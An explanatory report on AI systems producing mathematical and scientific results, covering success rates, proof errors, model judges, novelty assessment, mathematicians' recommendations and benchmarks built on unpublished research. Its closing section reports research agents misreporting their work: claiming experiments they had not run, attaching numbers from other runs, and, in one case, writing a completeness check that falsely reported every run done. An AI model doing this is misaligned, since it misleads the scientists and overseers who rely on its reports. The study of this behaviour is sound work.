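In an invented example, a developer tries 400 problems that suit its model and solves 45% of them, or 180. It then tries 3,600 harder ones and solves 5%, or another 180. Its overall success rate falls to 9%, even though the model is the same and has made twice as many discoveries. Removing problems once they are solved would also lower the rate, as it does on Epoch AI's list.

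Success rates also depend on how many agents are used, because more agents mean more chances to succeed. A rate from a swarm is therefore not directly comparable to a rate from one agent. Leech and colleagues infer from the modest computing time that the October results did not come from swarms of 10,000 agents, as earlier ones had. A developer can also choose which set to announce after seeing the results, which would favor high rates. The 9.3% figure is probably more useful than the other because it covers far more problems.

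Another comparison uses a public list of open problems in mathematics that OpenAI didn't choose and that AI models had ranked. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs in the release for 90 of the list's "top 500" problems, or 18%, about twice the overall rate. AI models may be poor judges of importance, and a famous problem is not always harder than an obscure one. Still, the model had clearly solved some problems that people cared about.

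### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper. The other two relied on a construction from that paper. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired another 14 proofs.

The total is 17 out of 722, or about 2.4%, a low rate for new mathematics. But this includes only the mistakes people found in four days, so the true rate is very likely higher. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems.

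Human mathematicians make mistakes too. When the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, it found 96 errors in 47 papers that had been in print for years. All were minor and correctable. So the 14 repairs are not a sign that the model's proofs are unusually error-prone, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in work of this difficulty.

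The results' dependence on one another is more worrying. The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by October 10. If either is wrong, the solution also fails, however carefully people have read it. A human mathematician who builds on a new theorem can usually wait until other specialists have studied it, but OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results at once and immediately used some of them to prove others.

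A complete Lean proof removes this problem because the proof has to include everything it depends on. Quanta Magazine reported that about a third of the October 6 results had formal proofs, and four days later Leech and colleagues found that 42% did. OpenAI may have added proofs in between, as it had promised to do when it obtained more, or the two counts may have used different methods. At 42%, the results on about 216 problems still depended on people to check them by reading.

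### What the failures would show

The average result in the October release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI. Leech and colleagues convert that, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. But that average covers only successes, and the model found results for fewer than one problem in ten. If each failure used as much computing as each success, the cost per result, including failures, was about eleven times as high, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. Failures could easily cost more than successes, since an agent that finds a proof can stop early.

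Epoch AI's figure of about $44,000 per solution on FrontierMath Erdős includes the cost of failed attempts, so it is closer to this higher range than the price of the successes alone suggests. The FrontierMath problems were also some of the hardest Erdős left, while OpenAI's 4,000 problems may have included many easier ones.

The average price of a result may also be a poor guide to what a breakthrough costs. OpenAI's standard procedure did not produce the paper on zeta's zeros or the proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Leech and colleagues suspect that the zeta result took far more than three hours. If so, the release contains hundreds of cheap results and at least one very expensive one.

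Publishing the number of attempts at each problem would help too. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That rules out step-by-step human guidance for those papers, but the same prompt may have failed several times before it worked. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The 10% figure is more useful to a mathematician with one problem and a small budget.

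The prompts matter because they may contain part of the answer. A mathematician who asks for a counterexample has told the model that the conjecture is probably false, and one who suggests a method may have supplied the main idea. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results, along with a summary of the model's reasoning for each. If OpenAI chose those ten because they were clear or impressive, they may not be typical of the other 362.

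A week before the release, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI gave an average cost, the approximate number of problems and the ten examples. This is considerably more than it disclosed with its ten results in August, but well short of what the group requested.

It is also hard to say which fields suit the model best without knowing how many problems it tried in each. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes 40 problems in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, together about a fifth of the release. If the model tried 400 problems in these two fields, it produced results for 19% of them, about twice its overall rate. If it tried 1,500, the rate would be only 5%, and these would be among its weaker subjects. A list of all 4,000 problems, with the field and outcome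 of each, would show the rate for every field.

There is not even a rough count of attempts for the Riemann hypothesis. In Torres's summary, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence of what a specialist and Claude can do together than of what Claude would do if simply given the problem. The Lean files contain the argument that worked, but not the number of approaches Alpöge and Claude abandoned, or the number of other famous problems Anthropic's mathematicians have tried with Claude and not solved.

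## How models and experts judge answers that have no key

Lean can check a proof, and a short program can check a matrix, but most answers in science and scholarship can't be checked in either way. Someone has to read them and decide whether they are right. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. Knowing that an answer is correct still doesn't establish whether anyone had found it before or how original it is.

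### Five hundred unanswered questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) proposed testing models on 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Most are about mathematics and science. The rest include questions about history and requests for the title of a half-remembered science-fiction book.

The questions were chosen from about 3 million unanswered ones on 80 sites, using three filters. The first used fixed rules to keep questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had enough views and votes, which left 33,916. In the second, GPT-4o attempted each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. o4-mini also estimated how likely the attempt was to be right and how likely an expert was to find the answer. Removing questions that looked too easy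 left 7,685, from which human reviewers chose the final 500.

The second filter already relies on a model to judge answers without a key. If o4-mini accepted wrong answers that looked right, the filter would have removed some hard questions.

Nie and colleagues expected models to be better at checking answers than at finding them. They tested this on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without giving the judging models the answer key. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly, but 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. As models got stronger, their judging improved faster than their answering.

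The 20% and the 65% are not really comparable, because a judge can score well on a hard exam by rejecting every answer. The published figures imply that 65 of the 500 answers in a further test were right. A judge that rejected all 500 would have been right 87% of the time, more often than the best judge in the study, which was right 85.4% of the time.

That judge was still useful. It combined o3 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had them guess the question from the answer, check the facts and logic, and then assess whether the answer was correct. It ran each step three times and rejected an answer after a single negative verdict. The judge accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right. An expert who read only those 40 would find that two in five were right, compared with about one in eight in the full set. However, the judge also rejected the other 49 right answers.

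The automated judge accepted 15% of o3-pro's answers to the unsolved questions, the highest share for any model. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, and it doesn't measure how many questions o3-pro solved. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one accepted answer. People were able to check 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited papers that do not exist, which the judge had failed to detect.

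The project's website was meant to let experts continue this work. As of June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* listed nine models, all from 2025, and still only ten solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest acceptance rate, 17.6%, but no confirmed solutions, while o3-pro had four. Probably few people have checked GPT-5's 88 accepted answers, though they may all be wrong. The website ranks models by confirmed solutions, so a model's rank also depends on how many of its answers volunteers have read.

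### Why most accepted answers can be wrong

Suppose 5% of a system's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right and the judge accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted answers, or 32%, are right.

The base rate is the share of answers that were correct before any judging. The table shows how the same judge's results change as the base rate changes.

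| Right answers per 1,000 | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A judge that looks reliable on an exam that models find fairly easy can therefore still be wrong about most of the answers it accepts on open problems. If only 50 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge can accept no more than about 5 of the 950 wrong ones for 90% of its accepted answers to be right.

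A second judge with the same error rates would help a lot if it made its mistakes independently. It would pass about 41 of the 45 right answers and only 9 or 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 81% of the answers it passed would be right. But language models learn from much of the same text, so an argument that fools one may well fool another. Extra rounds of checking by the same model are even less dependable. When Nie and colleagues increased o3's rounds of checking from three to five, it accepted fewer of the right answers, and the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 31% to 26%.

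When used as simple judges, Gemini also overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. Four of the five models that supplied answers came first in at least one judge's ranking. The three-round procedure with o3 removed most of this bias and ranked the models correctly, but Nie and colleagues could verify this only because they had the exam's answer key.

### Marking solar-cell statistics without the answers

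*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) measured how far a much newer judge depends on an answer key. The study used 755 questions about solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals. A question might ask for the median efficiency of a certain type of cell. A program had calculated the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so the researchers knew which answers were right.

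The small language model Qwen3-14B answered each question in six ways: once from memory, four times with different methods of searching the literature, and once with access to a database as well. That produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Three judges then marked the answers under three conditions: with the correct answer, with the retrieved material, and with only the question and the answer being marked.

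Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest judge, gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time when it had the correct answers and 84.9% of the time when it didn't. The 84.9% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the answers were wrong and a judge could often be right by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Without the key, Opus accepted 23% of the answers. If it had picked that 23% at random, its verdicts would still have matched the key about 66% of the time, mainly because most answers were wrong according to the key and Opus rejected most answers. Its actual agreement was about 19 percentage points higher, out of a possible 34. This gives a kappa of about 0.56 (Han and colleagues report 0.557), compared with 0.982 when Opus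 had the key.

Without the key, Opus accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones. About 61% of the answers it accepted were right. If only 5% of all the answers had been right, the same error rates would have lowered that share to about 25%.

The retrieved material hardly helped, raising kappa to only 0.576. Opus saw at most eight passages, too few to confirm a median calculated from hundreds of devices. With this material, it estimated that 20.8% of the answers were right, which was almost exactly the true figure because its errors canceled out. It rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones.

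The two weaker judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did far worse without the key. Both gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although it was the worst of the six and right only 4.2% of the time. Their full rankings were closer to random than to an exact reversal. Qwen3-14B also judged answers it had written itself, which may have made it more lenient.

Opus ranked the best system first but overrated it. It judged 66.4% of the answers based on the database to be right, when 52.6% were, because it accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. The wrong answers looked as plausible as the right ones because their numbers also came from a real database, but some used a mean where the question asked for a median, or a loose search that mixed different materials.

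These questions are an extreme case, since neither a person nor a model can confirm such a statistic by reasoning alone. A mathematical proof contains its whole argument, so a careful reader can in principle find any error. A proposed cause of a disease is more like the solar-cell questions, because the evidence that would settle it is not in the answer itself.

### Correct but already published

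A correct answer can still fail as a discovery if it is already known. In October 2025, people mistook GPT-5's solutions to ten Erdős problems for new results, when it had found them in published work. A judge checking only for correctness would have had little reason to object to those answers.

The Stack Exchange questions could mislead people in the same way. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a question with no answer on the site may have one in a journal. In that case, a correct answer would still help the person who asked, as they point out, but it would not be new knowledge.

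Searching the literature before announcing a result would catch many such errors, and language models are good at it. Cases are harder when someone has published a similar result but not the same one, because a judge then has to decide how much the two differ.

### Asking a model whether an idea is new

Systems that propose research ideas need a way to choose among them, and developers often ask a language model which ideas are new. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues tested how well this works. Most of them work at or have ties to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit.

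Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* takes two groups of examples from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. The more novel group has 154 highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The less novel group has 145 poorly rated papers whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. A third group has 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area and asked for a novel idea.

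Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that these last ideas were less novel than the best human ones. To test the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a model. The professor preferred the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs where the strongest judge's choice had contradicted the assumption.

Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects on the judge's verdicts. One prompt included the claim that reviewers at a top conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, followed by the question of which was the novel one. Another included only the question of which idea was novel. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs of human and AI ideas, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points to below 50%, counting ties as failures. The first prompt gave better accuracy but was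 partly untrue, since no reviewer had seen Claude's ideas.

If a judge gives two different verdicts on the same pair of ideas, at least one is wrong. This instability is therefore evidence of error that does not depend on the professor or on any assumption about the ideas.

Another change removed a warning against crediting trivial or incremental contributions. This made little difference to most judges when both ideas came from people, but it made every judge worse when one came from Claude. Claude's ideas may more often than people's be small variations on known methods, which judges mistake for novel ideas unless told to be strict.

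Giving the judge related papers helped some models but not others. In one case, a judge had rated a combination of two concepts as novel, in agreement with the human reviewers. When given one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". That description could also apply to the finding about bacterial DNA that Co-Scientist anticipated.

A stronger model with more access to the literature did not solve the problem either. Most of the judges in the study were older models, chosen because their training ended before the conference papers were due. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches. It scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

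The task was easier than most real ones, because the human ideas came from the top and bottom tenth of their fields. Judging whether a new system has better ideas than an old one requires a finer distinction. When Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare two models' ideas, changing only the prompt moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. If a developer reports a smaller improvement, the wording of the prompt could account for it.

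Model judges may also prefer ideas from models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) had models read the background to published computer science papers and propose research questions. Model judges rated these questions as more novel than the papers' own, while human experts preferred the papers' questions. The comparison gave the models an advantage, because it set the best of five generated questions against one from each paper. But the experts found many of the generated questions too narrow or too close to one earlier paper. The model judges often missed these problems unless asked about them directly.

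Some of these errors may be fixable. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) finds that models tend to choose "medium novelty" even when their own reasoning supports a different verdict, and it describes a method that improves their judgments by about 22% on average. But the method corrects one habit, and a model without that habit can still give a different verdict when the prompt changes.

### Known techniques and new constructions

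Epoch AI's tiers rate how much a problem matters, and its "human + AI" label records who solved it, but neither measures how original the method was. Experts can make finer distinctions, especially about how a result came about.

In July 2026, Epoch AI thought that AI had solved open problems by applying known techniques. A month later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some researchers felt the results had not opened up significant new areas of theory. Many open problems have gone years without anyone working on them directly, so a model may solve one with a reasonable argument that nobody had tried. One of the ten results OpenAI announced in August, the first example of a non-sofic group (an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate), bridged a gap between two earlier papers.

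Some specialists assessed the October results differently. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, thinks OpenAI's proof contains a completely new construction (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Her opinion is credible because she knows what people had already tried, but she gave it within days of the release, and other specialists may still trace parts of the construction to earlier work. If she is right, Epoch AI's description no longer fits every result.

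The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized his favorite trick in the same release. The trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick and two papers based on it appear in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems.

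Sauer's example suggests that a proof can be creative even when it uses a known technique. He repeats an old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they keep reusing. Seeing that a trick will work in an unexpected place can be the hardest part of a proof. By that standard, Epoch AI could have been right about the techniques in July and still have understated how original the results were.

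Other praise was about the importance of the results. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with the mathematician Alex Kontorovich saying that a human who had done this work would get an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Leech and colleagues put at least three of the results at that level. But solving a famous problem doesn't always take a new method, since a clever combination of old ones can be enough, and new methods can also solve problems that few people care about.

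Most of these opinions are also very early. The hosts of Proofs and Prompts began publishing reactions two days after the release and described them as the community's gut feeling. People who were stunned may have been more likely to write in. More reliable assessments will take longer because specialists first have to read the proofs and compare each idea with the literature.

### What mathematicians have asked of AI companies

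In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had not yet released the solutions. It had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed to create an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

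Some mathematicians doubted that a group with this origin could be independent. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, replies that members have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements. The group's first recommendations support him. The group begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use, a request OpenAI probably didn't welcome.

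AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. Under its recommendations, a mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it need only follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. The other recommendations are for results that nobody yet understands.

For these, a company should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. A thorough search would probably have found the existing Erdős solutions, and citations would give mathematicians like Sauer credit for their techniques. The company should also have its model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper and formalize the proof where possible.

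AGMAI also wants companies to say how they chose the problems and how many similarly difficult ones their models failed to solve. OpenAI partly met this request a week later by giving a figure of about 4,000 problems. But it posted the papers in its own online repository, while AGMAI had asked for one that no AI company controls.

AGMAI's most expensive recommendation would have companies pay for people to understand the results. It wants existing nonprofit institutions to distribute the money and mathematicians to direct the work. Scientific American reports that the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, raises a similar concern about how questions are chosen. Mathematicians often choose a question because it may lead to new techniques, while a company may choose one because it shows off a model.

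OpenAI's release of October 26 partly did this. Besides the local smoothing proof, it contained a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve) and a result on the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI had asked outside experts, its "shepherds", to organize groups around the results, and they recommended a different release strategy for each result.

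OpenAI calls these manuscripts "raw research data", which implies that understanding them is a separate task that somebody still has to do. The shepherds are experts in the field, as AGMAI would want, but OpenAI selected them and decided which results they would look after.

Universities will affect how much of this work gets done. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss AI and research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly. It also recommends more ways to publish explanations and databases. If hiring committees count only new theorems, a young mathematician who spends a year explaining a model's proof risks not getting a job.

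### Correct proofs that few people understand

On one view, a correct proof that hardly anyone understands adds to human knowledge as soon as people have good reason to believe it. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. Very few have worked through the roughly 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but many use the result.

They can use a new theorem in the same way. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. With a later improvement by Eric Bach, the test can settle whether a 100-digit number is prime with at most about 106,000 short calculations. The new proof covers the case of the hypothesis that this test needs, so the test is now certain to be right. Nobody has to follow the 17 million lines of Lean for that. (Other tests with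 the same certainty already existed, so the practical gain is small.)

The opposite view is that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and that a proof is valuable mainly for its ideas. AGMAI treats human understanding as the central purpose of the field. By custom, the people who sign a paper understand its argument, have checked it and can answer questions about it. A model's proof may have nobody who can do the same. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them for many new things, some of practical value. Knowing only that a theorem is true gives them much less to work with.

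Aaronson also notes the obvious reply that people could let AI understand and apply the theorems too. That might produce further theorems just as quickly. But people would then depend on AI to tell them what the theorems mean and which ones matter, and they would struggle to notice if it was wrong.

Both answers seem right about different things. People can know that a theorem is true without knowing why, and a complete Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem is enough to know that it is true. Human mathematicians sometimes don't know why either. The group that found a polynomial for M23 still can't explain conceptually why its method worked, and few people would say that this makes the polynomial less of a discovery.

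The first answer is weaker for results without a Lean proof, which still made up more than half of OpenAI's October release when Leech and colleagues counted. The main reason to believe one of these theorems is that competent people have followed the argument and found no gap, so even its truth is uncertain until they have done so.

What people do next also shows whether they have learned something from a proof. The unexplained Hadamard matrices led people to a general theorem and to new matrices, but Claude helped so much that this isn't a clean test of human understanding.

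## Tests built on unpublished research and invented worlds

Researchers often have an answer for months before they publish it. During that time they can ask an AI system the question, knowing it can't have read the answer, and they know the subject well enough to grade its response. Penadés and Costa tested Co-Scientist this way with their finding about bacterial DNA, but they had only one question.

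In 2026 several groups built larger tests on the same idea. Some use questions whose answers only a few people know. Others use questions that nobody has answered, and a scientist lists in advance what a good answer would need. A third kind uses invented worlds whose laws only the inventor knows. Results vary widely. In tests published in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten mathematics problems with unpublished solutions, but none of the 15 research papers it wrote met all the conditions scientists had set.

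### Theorems with unpublished proofs

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) began the mathematics test in February with ten questions from their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted the encrypted answers and released the key about a week later. The questions weren't entirely private, because they had tried about 20 candidates on commercial models to see which were suitable. By their reading of the terms, Google keeps such chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

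Anyone could enter the first round, and nobody formally graded it. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, language models collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. But some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to present. Recognizing the best attempt is part of solving the problem, so their selection makes the model look more independent than it was.

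For the second round, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return solutions, with no further human input. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor errors from major ones, the organizers asked the referees whether they would trust an expert to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

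For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave a passing answer. The best system got "six or seven" basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

The time people had spent solving a problem was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. A problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation had taken a group of mathematicians four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth had probably spent a third of his working time for two weeks on his problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it.

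Another problem shows how much a published paper can help even when the answer is secret. A Möbius band is made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that the strip must be more than √3, or about 1.73, times as long as it is wide, which settled a conjecture from 1977. For First Proof he restated the problem for bands made of triangles that can change shape, so that a system couldn't simply cite his theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years.

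Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof. Several solutions copied his phrasing, sometimes line by line, and even his labels, without citing him. The answer was new to the systems, but its central idea came from his proof. Schwartz had foreseen this possibility. Recognizing that a paper is relevant and adapting its argument is real mathematical work, but it is weaker evidence of originality than the heat-equation proof, even though each counts as one problem solved.

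The third round, in October, allowed problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind the five systems, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the systems' totals.

| System | Models it used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
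| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) | 0 |

Adding software around a model can improve or worsen its results. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone, while MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, about 52 times Astra's $36.

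This round scored answers from −1 to 1 and blanks as 0, so wrong answers could lose points. A system that expects either a perfect score or the worst one should therefore submit an answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. Withholding doubtful answers helps mathematicians, who may need days to find the error in a bad proof.

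Every problem in the third round was solved correctly by at least one system, so this benchmark may also be close to saturation. The systems' writing has improved less than their correctness. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

First Proof tests only the last stage of mathematical research, when somebody has already chosen the question and defined its terms. Abouzaid and colleagues consider the earlier stages at least as important, but wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A system that knows the rules also knows, as on an exam, that each problem has a short answer. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes ten number-theory problems, of which eight are proved but unpublished results and two are open conjectures. A larger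 set of this kind could help show how much harder problems are when nobody has solved them.

### Two papers graded by the people who had done the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to whole research projects. The researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then had the paper's authors review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

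They ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One studies "personas", the characters that language models can take on, and how well people can control them. The other concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was prepared for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full web access.

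| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem themselves, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and noted that they resembled their own early ideas.

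The agents went wrong when they began testing those hypotheses. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it saw some positive results from the first and ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data, and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent still had more than 100 hours left, and both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

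The agents also received feedback that their papers weren't good enough. Each had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance across about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the objections the human experts later made, including that the data was hand-picked. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

Two rejections are very little evidence about a success rate. Before the runs, the survey's median estimate was a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better. If each paper had that chance, both would still fail 49% of the time. The records of what went wrong are more informative than the count. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days and found a better dataset, but again ran experiments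 that were too small and produced nothing novel.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had studied the same questions with their own methods, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Some of the evaluation's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose. Ordinary peer review isn't a reliable standard either. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. These problems would matter more if the papers had been borderline. But the papers received overall scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, so a more sympathetic reviewer would probably have rejected them too.

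### Fifteen research directions and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with a much larger test. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One would test how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. As far as the scientists know, nobody has published these studies, so there is no reference answer. Each of nine agents received the original papers, code and data, and wrote all 15 follow-ups.

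Since nobody knew the results, the scientists specified what a follow-up would have to do. Claude Opus 5 turned their conditions into a detailed task description and two rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents could read all the conditions before they started. A valid paper had to meet three of them:

- **Integrity:** the paper describes work that the agent actually did, and its numbers match the records.
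- **Completeness:** the agent hands in all the required files, such as a plan dated before the experiments and a log of each run.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the standard the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

None of the 135 papers met all three criteria. Only one was complete, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table compares the leading agents on each item of the two rubrics, the second of which covers completeness and sufficiency.

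| Agent | Papers that passed the whole integrity check | Integrity items passed | Other items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| The other six | 0 of 90 | 54–67% | 44–71% |

Requiring a paper to pass every item makes the test very strict. A hypothetical paper with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent items has only a 13% chance of passing them all. If a paper has to pass only 90% of the items about the scientist's standard, four of Astra's 15 papers pass that part.

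Some of the items also go beyond what a journal would normally require. The most common failure was inadequate files or records, in 128 of the 135 papers. Fewer papers, 83, missed the scientific targets, and the judge didn't fault the other 52 on that count. Those 52 weren't necessarily good papers, since 120 of the 135 broke requirements about the method and 104 had inadequate analysis, and a peer reviewer would care about both. Still, these details make the agents look closer to useful research than "none of 135" does.

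The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't completed. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments against the faulty schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

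Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked by hand 256 numerical claims from 18 of the 114 papers that Lee and colleagues call "not honest". About four in five of the unsupported numbers had been taken from a different experiment, measure or run in the agent's files rather than invented. The checks for outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, almost never found any.

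A misattributed number misleads the reader as much as an invented one but is harder to detect. A program that only checks whether a number appears anywhere in the agent's files would accept 87–95% of the misattributed ones. To catch them, a program has to establish which experiment each number came from.

The exact figure of 114 depends on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which also scored highest on the test. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with a different model and different software, twice as many passed the integrity check. The ranking of the developers stayed the same, so it may be more reliable than the pass rate.

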